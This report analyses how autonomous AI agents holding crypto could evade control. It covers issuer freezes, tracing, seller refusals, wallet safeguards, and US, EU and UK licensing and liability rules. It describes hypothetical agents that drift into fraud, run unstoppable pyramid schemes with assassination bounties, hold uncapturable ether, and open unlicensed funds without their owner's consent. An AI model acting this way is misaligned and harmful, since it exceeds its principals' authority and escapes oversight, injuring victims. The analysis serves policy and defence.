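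An AI agent might find better margins in markets that law-abiding competitors avoid. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue could drift into spam, fraud or other illegal work because it pays more, even if its developer did not intend this. They think that training models to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not remove it. If honest work pays barely enough for an agent to survive, the agents that grow may be disproportionately those that break the law or use stolen computing power.

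Qu and colleagues argue that such agents could matter even if they were rare, because early computer viruses, botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one person's control) and blockchains were also rare and had lasting effects. The comparison works best for agents that steal computing power, since viruses and botnets spread cheaply by using other people's machines. Blockchains grew because many people chose to run and pay for them. An agent that buys its servers needs more paying customers for each additional copy, so agents of this type could remain rare for a long time.

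The rarity of such agents would still be poor protection if one of them had a large fortune or caused serious harm. Truth Terminal's wallet held $43 million on paper in January 2025. An agent with that much in a currency it could easily spend could pay $180 a week for more than 4,000 years without earning anything.

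## Where agent-held crypto can still be frozen, traced or refused

A private key lets an agent sign payments, but stablecoin issuers can still freeze its tokens, exchanges can hold its deposits, and cloud companies can refuse to serve it. These controls were tested on 29 October 2026, when North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle froze over $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026). A week later, nobody had frozen any of the stolen bitcoin.

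### Four properties and three dangers

In a position paper first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Marino and Juels argue that crypto gives AI agents ways to cause harm that ordinary money does not. They start from four properties of blockchains, two of which concern control. "Sovereignty" means that no bank or government can freeze an account or halt a payment. "Immutability" means that nobody can erase a transaction or contract once the network has accepted it. Together, these two properties make an agent's harmful acts hard to stop or undo, a danger Marino and Juels call autonomy.

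Pseudonymity means the blockchain shows addresses but not names. The danger is anonymity, because investigators may be unable to connect a crime to an agent, or may not notice that an agent was involved. The remaining property, trustless exchange, lets strangers do business without trusting each other or having a court to turn to, because smart contracts pay automatically. This could help an agent attract suppliers and accomplices, some of whom would not know their customer was a program. Marino and Juels call this automaticity.

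All three dangers appear in their example of an agent whose pyramid scheme nobody can dismantle. The authorities may never learn which agent is behind it. The agent then uses the proceeds to bet on the deaths of politicians and publishes another contract that offers a bounty for killing them. That contract could still pay an assassin after somebody shuts the agent down.

Marino and Juels acknowledge several gaps in their argument. Exchanges can identify and block customers who convert crypto into ordinary money. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and the public record sometimes reveals who controls an address. Some contracts have "escape hatches" that let someone stop them, and Ethereum's users have reversed a theft at least once. Marino and Juels also accept that developers may succeed in making agents safe, which would reduce the dangers.

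Marino and Juels argue that the harm from AI agents is "categorically new" because agents can work at a much larger scale, make mistakes, seek money as a step towards other goals, and develop dangerous abilities unnoticed. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but they do not establish that it is a new kind of harm. A critic could still call the crimes familiar crypto crimes with a new culprit. An issuer can freeze an address in the same way whether a person or a program controls it. The clearest difference, as LoPucki noted, is that nobody can threaten a program with prison, so prosecutors cannot offer it a shorter sentence in return for a private key.

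### How an issuer freezes tokens

A stablecoin's smart contract records how many tokens each address holds and can include a list of blocked addresses that only the issuer can change. The contract rejects transfers from a listed address, even when the owner signs them with the correct key. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can stop an address from sending or receiving tokens in this way, according to DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime*.

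Tether took 37 minutes to block the USDT stolen from Binance, and Circle froze $823 million of USDC soon after, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an automated summary of reporting by the crypto news site Unchained. Tether froze almost $1.57 billion and the crypto company Ripple roughly $200 million, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026). By 23 November, the authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

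Basis Desk contrasts the 44% that issuers and others had frozen by early November with a recovery rate of about 3% after the 2025 Bybit theft. Faster action explains only part of the difference. The Bybit hackers took ether and tokens tied to it, while a large part of the Binance loss was in stablecoins, whose issuers can be asked to freeze them.

Tether had frozen more than $7 billion by November 2026, working with over 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, according to 채 (2026), in *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동*. In April the total was $4.4 billion, so the Binance theft accounts for more than half of the increase. Tether has since formed a task force with the Tron blockchain and the tracing company Chainalysis to block criminal funds before anyone reports them.

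Tether sometimes freezes tokens without waiting for a court order. In April it froze $344 million in two wallets on information from US authorities and in coordination with the Treasury's sanctions office, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. Tether did not say what the wallets' owners had allegedly done. A US court did issue a restraining order over the Binance USDC, at the government's request, according to Zengin Okay (2026), in *ABD, Binance saldırısında çalınan 1,1 milyar dolarlık kripto varlığın geri alınması için*. A court in Abu Dhabi also ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026).

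Freezing tokens does not return them to the victim. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to somebody else, and Basis Desk reports that Tether has returned around $1.2 billion this way. Circle's contract has no equivalent function. *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the US government has sued for $1.17 billion of frozen USDC on 18 blockchains, and that Circle may have to create replacements because it cannot move those tokens. Replacement could be especially useful against an AI agent, because victims could recover their money even if the agent had a sealed key.

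Freezing wallets quickly also leads to mistakes. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the wallets frozen after the Binance theft did not belong to hackers. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blocked 4,858 addresses in twelve months and that only 3.6% of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked. That could mean Tether rarely makes mistakes, or that its mistakes are hard to correct. EMM Legal advises people on challenging freezes, so it has an interest in the second explanation. However, Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, which makes a late appeal difficult.

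The Binance theft was also close to the best case for freezing funds. The victim was a large company that noticed the theft quickly and knew which addresses had received its money. If an agent slowly builds up savings by trading, there is no victim to report it, so an issuer would not know which address to block or have a reason to block it.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act of 2025 (*119th Congress Public Law 27*), the first federal US law on stablecoins, requires issuers to be able to freeze their tokens. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. In the Act, a "lawful order" is a final and valid order under federal law from a court or an authorized federal agency. Such an order can require an issuer to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) tokens it has issued, or to prevent their transfer. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and the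 people affected must be able to appeal.

Issuers must have the technical means to obey. They must also keep records, report suspicious activity and verify the identity of account holders, according to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet. The identity checks may go further than those issuers face now, according to Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*. But most people get stablecoins from an exchange or another user, not from the issuer. An agent that received USDC as payment for its work would not normally need an account with Circle, so Circle could freeze its tokens without knowing who was behind the agent.

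The rules for foreign issuers matter here because Tether has its headquarters in El Salvador. Exchanges and similar businesses may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless the company can carry out lawful orders and does so, according to the statute as reproduced by PolicyRisk, a legal reference site. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury is considering whether trading platforms should check a token's contract for functions that seize, freeze and burn tokens. Platforms could then confirm these powers in the code instead of relying on the issuer's promise.

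The Act ensures that an issuer can freeze tokens, but not that it will do so within 37 minutes. An issuer that waited for a final order would probably have been too late to stop the Binance hackers, who could have exchanged their tokens for other assets before the order was issued. The Act also has no effect on bitcoin or ether, because neither has an issuer.

### Coins without an issuer

Ether can sometimes be frozen, because much of it sits on secondary networks that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. One of these, Arbitrum, belongs to a DAO and has a 12-member Security Council with emergency powers. In April 2026 a thief took $292 million from the DeFi service Kelp DAO and moved some of it to Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

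According to the law firm Travers Smith's note *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, the council did this by upgrading a contract on Ethereum that governs Arbitrum. It used the same power after the Binance theft. According to Basis Desk, nine of the twelve members signed a temporary replacement for the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum. The replacement then sent two transactions on behalf of the hackers' address without their key, moving 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens into a holding address. The council needed no court order because its authority comes from the network's constitution, so in this case a DAO made the money easier to seize.

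Other secondary networks could probably do something similar. Basis Desk cites the monitoring site L2BEAT, which found that 79 of 83 such networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect. But a council that used its powers often would drive away users who chose crypto to avoid this kind of control, so it has a reason to reserve them for large thefts.

The main Ethereum network has no council, but its users intervened in July 2016 after a thief drained an early investment fund called The DAO. Most adopted new software that moved about 3.6 million ether out of the thief's reach. A minority refused and kept the original blockchain going as Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's users did not repeat this for Bybit. The Binance hackers' ether on the main network was still untouched on 5 November, along with 18,270 bitcoin worth about $1.4 billion.

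A government can still seize coins in a non-custodial wallet if it gets the key. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the United States has custody of about $15 billion in bitcoin that was once in such wallets. Prosecutors allege that the money came from criminal schemes connected to Prince Holding Group, which the Treasury has sanctioned. Bitcoin moves only with a valid signature, so someone must have obtained the keys or the help of a person who had them. The same method would work on an agent whose key is stored on an ordinary server.

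### Tracing money to an exchange

Anybody can trace payments on a public blockchain without a court order. An analyst starts from a known address, follows each transfer to the next address, and looks for signs that several addresses have the same owner. For instance, a single payment may draw on coins at several addresses, which suggests that one person holds the keys to all of them. The trail becomes useful to the police when it reaches an exchange, because the exchange normally knows its customer's name and a court can order the exchange to disclose it.

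Tracing can be very fast. An official quoted by the US Department of Justice said Secret Service investigators had identified and frozen some of the Binance money within minutes. The FBI passed information about the stolen coins to exchanges and similar firms. Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs said further recovery depended on finding the funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

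An exchange that holds the coins can refuse to pay them out under its own rules, because the customer is under sanctions, or because a court has ordered it to. Exchanges differ greatly in how carefully they check. Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that over roughly the next two years the exchange still profited from hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions linked to organized crime. Court-appointed monitors supervised it for part of that time.

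Tracing also has limits. Mixers such as Tornado Cash can hide the link between sender and recipient, and an address does not show whether its owner is a person or a program.

Exchanges were the main point of control when people needed ordinary money to buy nearly anything. An agent that needs only servers and a language model may never use one. Marino and Juels accept that exchanges can reveal an owner's identity, but warn that stablecoins reduce the need for exchanges as people spend the tokens directly. For an agent that pays for everything in crypto, the sellers it buys from are a more important point of control than exchanges.

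### Websites and suppliers

A court can order hosting and domain companies to take down a website, but this can be slow. In the Ooki DAO case, the order came more than eight months after the CFTC sued. Companies can act sooner on their own, as some did when the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash. If a site sells an agent's work, taking it down cuts off the agent's income but does not affect its savings. If the site is how people reach a fraudulent smart contract, removing it protects most potential victims, since few people would send money directly to an address they had found on a blockchain.

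Computing providers have more power over an agent, since a single host can shut it down whatever its balance, as Qu and colleagues note. Once the host knows which customer to cut off, it can delete a server within minutes. It doesn't need a court order if the agent has broken its terms of service. Sanctions would also require a US company to stop serving a listed customer.

A company that sells access to a language model is better placed than a cloud company to notice what an agent is doing. The cloud company sees a program running on a rented machine, while the model's supplier receives the agent's requests, such as instructions to write a hundred messages to potential fraud victims. If the agent buys access through a reseller, however, the supplier may not know which customer sent the requests.

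The main weakness of this control is that, as Marino and Juels point out, well-meaning suppliers may sell computing to a harmful agent without knowing that their customer is a program. Even if one seller refuses, the agent keeps its money and can try another, whereas a frozen stablecoin can't be spent with any seller.

### An agent with $1 million

Suppose an agent has $1 million of USDC in a wallet that only it controls, and investigators have linked the wallet to a fraud. The balance would cover 100 weeks of renting graphics processors at $10,000 a week. If Circle freezes the address, the agent keeps its key and its balance but cannot pay for even one week. If it has already paid for a week, it can keep running until that week ends, unless the seller cuts it off sooner.

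If the agent keeps its savings in ether on the main Ethereum network, no issuer can freeze them. To spend them, the agent still has to find a seller who accepts ether or exchange some of it for stablecoins or dollars.

| How the agent pays | Who can stop the payment or the service | What the authorities can freeze |
|---|---|---|
| USDC sent straight to the seller | Circle and the seller | All the USDC in the wallet |
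| USDC sold at an exchange, then a bank payment | Circle, the exchange, the bank and the seller | The USDC, and any money at the exchange or bank |
| Ether sent straight to the seller | The seller | None of the ether left in the wallet |
| Ether sold at an exchange for USDC, then sent to the seller | The exchange, Circle and the seller | Whatever has reached the exchange or become USDC |

The seller appears in every row, so a seller's refusal to supply the agent is the only one of these controls that works whatever the agent holds. If the agent pays directly in ether, the only other possible control is for most of the firms that process Ethereum's transactions to refuse to include the payment, which is unlikely.

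Holding ether exposes the agent to price changes. On 5 November 2026 ether cost $2,249, so $1 million would have bought about 445 ether. Within a month the price on CoinLab's website had fallen to $1,596. The agent's ether would then have been worth about $710,000, enough for 71 weeks of computing instead of 100. About $81,000 of that loss, or eight weeks of computing, would have come from a 10.2% fall on the last day. To cover $1 million in bills after the whole month's fall, the agent would have had to start with about $1.41 million in ether.

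The price of ether could equally have risen, so this is a risk rather than a fixed charge. But an agent that relies on its savings has to pay its bills on time, and may have to sell when the price is low. This volatility limits how long such an agent can be expected to keep running, even if no regulator acts.

### Safeguards inside the wallet

Allen and colleagues argue that as agents gain more access to infrastructure, safeguards in the AI model will not be enough, and the systems around it will need protections too. Marino and Juels suggest several that an owner can build into a wallet. The simplest is a spending limit like those on hosted wallets. Such a limit would have prevented the agent Lobstar Wilde from sending away all its tokens in one payment.

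A wallet can also require more than one signature. The agent, its owner and a lawyer might each have one key, with any two required for a payment. The agent could then spend nothing unless the owner or the lawyer agreed. This would also help a court, because the owner and the lawyer could together return stolen money without the agent.

Both safeguards work well for owners who want them, probably including most businesses. But like the limits on hosted wallets, they don't cover other wallets the agent creates. Marino and Juels distinguish agents whose developers give them a wallet from agents that learn to use crypto without being given one. A developer who never meant an agent to have a wallet would have no reason to set a limit.

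An off switch, a function that lets a named person pause or close a smart contract, has the same weakness, but more severely. Honest developers have good reason to include one, since it can stop losses when somebody finds a fault. But an agent that launches a pyramid scheme will leave it out, and nobody can add it to an immutable contract later.

Marino and Juels also want developers to test before release whether an agent tends to create fraudulent contracts or hide its transactions, and whether it can teach itself to use a blockchain. They argue that access to crypto should count as a "dangerous capability", a term for abilities that suggest an AI system could cause great harm. Developers already test for some of these capabilities, and evaluations of whether a model can copy itself have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Such tests could catch a problem before an agent has any money,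 but they would not stop someone from downloading a freely available model, training it further and releasing the result anonymously.

### Safeguards that don't need the owner's consent

Monitoring can cover agents whose owners don't cooperate. Marino and Juels suggest adapting existing blockchain fraud-detection software to also detect patterns typical of AI agents, such as how they time or structure payments. But harmful agents are likely to be rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million addresses belong to them, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful addresses and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. If an issuer froze every flagged address, most of them would belong to innocent users. Investigators could still use the alarms to decide where to look first.

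A token could be designed so that payments can be reversed. In one design, a payment can be challenged for a short time, and appointed judges can freeze the disputed tokens during that period and return them later. The rule would apply to every holder, including an agent with a sealed key. But sellers would have to wait before relying on a payment, and people who disliked the rule could use a different token. Bitcoin and ether payments would remain irreversible unless the people who run those networks agreed to change them.

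Stablecoin issuers could go further and ask for proof that a person has approved any unusual payment, such as a face scan in a mobile app. Marino and Juels think researchers should study this, along with the ways an agent might deceive people into approving its payments without thinking. Issuers could refuse transfers that lack this proof, so the check would not depend on the owner's cooperation. But millions of ordinary users would also have to identify themselves to spend a currency that many of them chose because they could use it anonymously.

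## What licensing and capital rules apply to an AI agent

Licensing and capital rules aim to keep unfit or underfunded firms away from customers before any harm is done, whereas issuers and exchanges usually freeze crypto after somebody has reported a crime. The rules therefore apply mostly to businesses that serve other people. Like a human investor, an AI agent that trades or spends only its own money generally needs no licence or minimum capital, however rich it becomes. An agent that sells a token to the public or invests other people's money can come under these rules, but a regulator then needs a person or company to hold responsible.

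### What triggers a licence

A US business needs the licence that Ooki DAO lacked, as a futures commission merchant, if it takes customers' orders and collateral for futures or leveraged trades. A money transmitter accepts money, or something that substitutes for it, from one person and passes it to another person or place. Guidance from FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, applies that definition to virtual currency by distinguishing three roles:

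- A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services.
- An exchanger is in the business of exchanging it for ordinary money or for other virtual currency.
- An administrator is in the business of issuing it and can also withdraw it from circulation.

Exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, so they must register, keep records and report suspicious activity. Users have none of these duties. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a user may earn, mine or create virtual currency as well as buy it. An agent that writes product descriptions for USDC and spends the USDC on servers is therefore doing what a user does.

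Different rules apply if the agent handles other people's payments. Suppose a client buys a website from an agent for $2,000, and the agent pays a freelancer $500 to draw the pictures. The agent is paying its own supplier. If the client instead sends the agent $500 to forward to a freelancer the client has hired, the agent is transmitting money. US rules exempt some payments that are part of selling something else, but FinCEN does not apply this exemption to a business whose only service is moving money.

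One sentence in the 2013 guidance covers buying or selling virtual currency "for any reason", but it applies only to exchangers and administrators, so it does not seem to cover an agent just because the agent trades bitcoin all day. FinCEN later described a user as someone who buys "on the user's own behalf", and in January 2014 it told a company that investing in virtual currency purely for itself did not make it a money transmitter.

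### What capital rules add

Capital rules normally apply only to firms that need a licence. The CFTC requires a futures commission merchant to have adjusted net capital of at least $1 million or 8% of the margin required on the positions it carries for others, whichever is greater. Adjusted net capital is roughly the firm's liquid assets minus its debts, with deductions for assets that could lose value. A firm whose customers must post $50 million in margin needs $4 million. The fees that bZeroX reported from Ooki's protocol, about $550,000 over two years, would have covered just over half the $1 million minimum.

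Other licensed firms need less capital. US states license money transmitters separately from FinCEN, and a model law many states have adopted requires a net worth of at least $100,000 or 3% of assets, whichever is higher. MiCA, the European Union's crypto regulation, requires at least €50,000 to €150,000 in capital, depending on the service, or a quarter of the previous year's fixed costs if that is higher.

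These figures are all minimums, so they don't limit how much a firm or anyone else may own. Escaping the rule saves an agent the cost of complying with it, which matters if the agent competes with licensed firms, but saves nothing for an agent without customers, because the rule would not have applied to it.

### Trading one's own money

Holding or trading one's own money generally requires no licence in the United States. The law distinguishes traders, who buy and sell for themselves, from dealers, who make a business of trading with others. However, the CFTC caps traders' speculative positions in 25 commodity futures contracts, including wheat and crude oil, and anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares must disclose it. These rules restrict influence over a single market or company but do not cap a trader's total wealth. Laws against fraud, market manipulation and tax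 evasion also apply, whether or not the trader needs a licence.

In February 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule to narrow the exemption. The rule would have required some large traders to register as dealers if they regularly supplied much of the buying and selling in a market, even with their own money. It exempted traders with less than $50 million in assets. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that November, finding that the SEC had gone beyond the statute's definition of a dealer. Congress could still set a similar size threshold, which would cover very wealthy agents as well as hedge funds.

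Part of the gap blamed on crypto therefore exists without it. The following table compares an agent that trades through its owner's account at an exchange with one that has its own key:

| | Account at an exchange | Key held only by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to trade its own money | None | None |
| Minimum capital | None | None |
| Limit on total wealth | None | None |
| Who knows the owner's name | The exchange | Possibly nobody |
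| How a court can take the money | By an order to the exchange | By getting the key, or through an issuer that can replace the tokens |

Crypto changes only the last two rows, by weakening identification and seizure, but this is a large change. An agent can't open a bank or brokerage account in its own name, so without crypto it must use a person's account, and that person legally owns the money. The agent may trade without a licence, but someone can be taxed, sued or ordered to stop it.

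The same exemption for own-account trading may be more dangerous when applied to an AI agent than to a person. Lawmakers can tolerate light supervision of human traders partly because they bear their own losses and can go to prison for fraud. If an agent's deployer has disappeared, nobody is in that position. An agent may also run thousands of copies at once, although a company can hire thousands of traders too.

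### Selling a token to the public

An agent that issues and sells a token may need to register the sale as a securities offering. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1946, people are buying a security if they invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In February 2025, SEC staff said typical memecoins don't meet this test because their value comes from speculation, not from anybody's management. The staff's view doesn't bind courts, and it would not cover every agent's token. If an agent promises to spend the proceeds on improving its trading so that the token gains value, buyers are relying on its efforts, or on those of whoever runs it.

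To register securities, a seller must publish detailed information about itself and its business, but it doesn't have to hold a minimum amount of capital. The rules are stricter if the agent promises that its token will always be worth a dollar, because the GENIUS Act allows only approved companies to issue such tokens.

The 2013 guidance also treats as a money transmitter a person who creates units of a decentralized currency and sells them for ordinary money. FinCEN seems to have had bitcoin miners in mind and relaxed the rule for them in 2014. It is unclear whether the rule applies to a joke token that an agent sells for another cryptocurrency.

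The EU's MiCA regulation requires anyone who offers an ordinary crypto token to the public to be a legal person, such as a company, and generally to publish a document describing the token and its risks. An agent that sells its own token to Europeans with no company behind it is already breaking these rules. But MiCA exempts tokens with no identifiable issuer, like bitcoin, from its rules for issuers, and an anonymous developer could try to make an agent's token look like one of these.

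### Pooling investors' money

An agent that collects money from investors and trades it for them faces the most rules. Shares in the pool would probably be securities, because the investors' profits depend on the agent's trading. The SEC reached this conclusion in 2017 about The DAO, an investment fund that had been hacked a year earlier. Holders could vote on investments, but the SEC found that they relied on the founders and on curators who chose which proposals went to a vote. It added that running a fund through smart contracts did not exempt the fund from securities law.

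Other licences depend on what the pool buys. If it trades futures or leveraged crypto, whoever runs it normally has to register with the CFTC as a commodity pool operator, although pools with no more than 15 investors and $400,000 in contributions may be exempt. A pool that invests mainly in securities may have to register as an investment company. MiCA requires authorization for managing clients' crypto portfolios, and the firm needs at least €50,000 in capital and a director who lives in the EU.

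Not every licence requires much capital. The CFTC sets no general minimum capital requirement for pool operators, and an investment company needs only $100,000 in net assets before it offers shares to the public. The $1 million minimum applies if the agent also accepts customers' orders and collateral as a futures commission merchant. Investors in a pool bear its losses, so regulators rely more on disclosure, audits and separate custody of the money. These safeguards are harder to arrange for an agent with a sealed key, because an auditor can see the balance on the blockchain but can't ask the agent's owner to explain a suspicious transfer.

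An unlicensed agent therefore gains the most from avoiding regulation, and can do the most harm to customers, when it pools their money. An agent that pools money also has to advertise, which gives regulators a chance to find it. Yu and colleagues examined agents trading pooled money, all of which had public projects behind them.

### Who is liable now

US law doesn't recognize an AI agent as a person, so it attributes the agent's actions to someone else. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that an agent can manage assets and make transactions, but it can't own the assets or be sued when a transaction fails. Hoppe concludes that the legal system "still needs a defendant". Nearly every state has adopted a model law on electronic contracts that lets a program make an agreement without anyone reviewing it. The drafters' commentary treats the program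 as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

Suppose Nadia gives a commercial AI agent $20,000 and tells it to make as much money as it can. Without asking her, it advertises a trading fund, collects $300,000 from 60 people and loses half of it on leveraged bets. In a civil case, the CFTC would have to show that the fund was hers, and could point out that she launched the agent, set its goal and could stop it. It would not normally have to prove that she meant to run an unregistered pool. Prosecutors would have more trouble, since most serious charges require proof of what she knew.

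The investors could sue Nadia for the $150,000 they lost. They might also sue the company that developed the agent, but they would have to show that the product was defective or the company was careless. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida ruling in which a federal judge let such claims proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. That ruling came before any trial, and product liability law covers deaths more readily than trading losses, which many states leave to contract law. Nadia's contract with the developer probably also makes her responsible for how she uses the agent.

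Her best argument would be that she could not have foreseen the fund. Hoppe writes that current doctrines assume intent, foreseeability and clear authority, all of which are hard to identify when an agent chooses its own methods. But the agent's instruction was so open-ended that a court might find the risk obvious. She would have a stronger case if she had asked the agent only to book a hotel.

### When the deployer is unknown or gone

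An anonymous deployer is still legally responsible, but nobody can collect from them until someone identifies them. US courts let plaintiffs sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from companies that may know the name, such as a cloud host or an exchange. This works if the deployer ever paid one of them from an identifiable account.

The government can also sue the property itself, in a civil forfeiture case. Prosecutors ask a court to rule that certain assets were involved in a crime, and anyone with a claim to the assets may object in court. Property used in an unlicensed money transmitting business can qualify, so the government can take an agent's money over a licensing violation without a known defendant, provided it can gain control of the coins.

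If the deployer has died, their coins belong to the heirs, who may not know about them or be able to spend them. A living deployer who walks away remains liable for what the agent did while under their control. Victims of later harm would probably argue that it was careless to release an agent without any means of stopping it. Qu and colleagues point out that carelessness gets harder to prove over time, because an agent that changes its strategies and starts copies of itself may behave very differently from the program its deployer released.

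### The stalled US crypto bill

The Clarity Act would have settled some of these questions for decentralized finance. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes it as the first full legal framework for crypto in the United States. It would give most oversight to the CFTC and the rest to the SEC, the larger agency. The House passed a version in 2025, but on 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026), leaving it short of the 60 votes it needed.

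The text of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* from July 2026 shows how lawmakers proposed to deal with services that have no obvious operator. It defines a DeFi trading protocol as a blockchain system where people trade under predetermined, non-discretionary rules and no one else has custody of their assets. Such a protocol would lose its decentralized status in any of three situations:

- A person, or a group acting together, can control it or materially change how it works.
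- It doesn't run solely on transparent rules fixed in advance in its code.
- A person or group can block people from using it.

The SEC would then write rules for whoever controls the protocol, based on what they do, such as brokerage or custody, regardless of the technology. The bill would not require software to register "in its own capacity".

Under the Senate Republicans' crypto market structure bill, a DAO's voting system would not count as a controlling group merely because it operates. The bill would direct the SEC to focus on actual control, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Token holders who vote independently would therefore be safer than under the CFTC's theory in the Ooki case, but a few large holders who coordinated their votes would not. The bill would also protect security councils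 that respond to a hacking emergency within limits published beforehand.

The revision that Republicans released on 10 September would have required those who control protocols that fail the test to register with the CFTC, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). It also limited the DeFi provisions to spot and cash transactions, so they would not have protected a leveraged trading platform like Ooki's.

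The bill does not seem to provide for a protocol that an AI agent controls. Suppose an agent alone has the administrator keys to an exchange and adjusts the exchange's rules each day. The agent is not a person, so the exchange would pass the first and third parts of the test unless somebody controls the agent. It would fail the second part because its rules are not fixed in advance, so it would not count as decentralized and would get no exemption. But the bill puts the duty to register on controlling persons, and if there were none, nobody would have to apply for a licence.

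Other parts of the bill would help the authorities act through intermediaries. Crypto brokers, dealers and exchanges would have to verify their customers and report suspicious activity. The Treasury would issue guidance, including on screening for sanctioned addresses, for American-owned websites that send users' instructions to DeFi protocols. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges could hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 days, or 180 if the authorities asked in writing, and would be protected from private lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The DeFi Education Fund counts 25 sections on sanctions and money laundering, alongside protections for software developers and for people who keep their own keys. According to CryptoSlate, the exemptions for DeFi would leave regulators' powers against fraud and manipulation in place.

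The CLARITY Act had still not passed by mid-November, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). The current text expires on 3 January 2027, after which Congress would have to start again. Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects no progress before 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026). Banks and exchanges are now looking to the SEC and CFTC for answers (PYMNTS, *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC*, 2026). Agencies can act faster than Congress, but a later administration can reverse their rules.

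### What lawmakers and regulators have said about agents

A House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026 addressed agents' payments more directly than the Clarity Act does. Heath Tarbert of Circle said that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Lawmakers asked how to check identity when software starts a payment, PYMNTS reports. Circle profits if agents pay in USDC, so Tarbert had a commercial reason to argue for such systems. The lawmakers' question matters more for regulation, since dishonest agents could use these systems too.

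Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) says customers are likely to let AI systems start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. The review, published in July, found existing regulation broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI gains autonomy, according to *The Mills Review*, a note by the law firm CMS.

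A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will keep its two main accountability regimes. One makes named senior managers answerable for their part of a firm, and the other requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. Both suit a bank that deploys an agent, because the bank already has a licence and managers, but they offer little help with an agent that has no firm behind it. The FCA also agreed to review its "perimeter", the boundary between activities that need its permission and those that don't, within three to six months. The review is more relevant to independent agents, because it could determine whether an agent's trading stays outside the perimeter.

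The European Union's existing boundary is vague. MiCA excludes fully decentralised services only in a non-binding recital, and it doesn't define the term. There is a good case that the exclusion covers an immutable trading contract. But an agent that takes clients' coins and decides how to invest them does the work of an intermediary, even though it is not a person. A court could reasonably hold that the exclusion does not cover the agent and that its deployer is liable for running an unauthorised service.

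### Making the agent a legal person

Some scholars suggest giving agents a limited legal personality so that victims and regulators would have someone to sue. Companies are legal persons for similar practical reasons, and their status doesn't depend on having feelings. Qu and colleagues describe a version in which a court could fine an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would not gain human rights such as a vote.

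Proposals to give AI systems legal personality have met political resistance. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons", which would be responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not propose it, and by 2020 Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

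The main objection to making an agent a legal person is that it would shield the deployer. Suppose Tomas registers his agent as a legal person and posts a $50,000 bond. The agent sends him its profits every evening, so its wallet rarely holds more than $5,000. It then defrauds its customers of $900,000. If only the agent is liable, the victims can recover $55,000 and Tomas keeps the profits he has already received. Under present law, they could argue that the agent was his tool and claim the full $900,000 from him.

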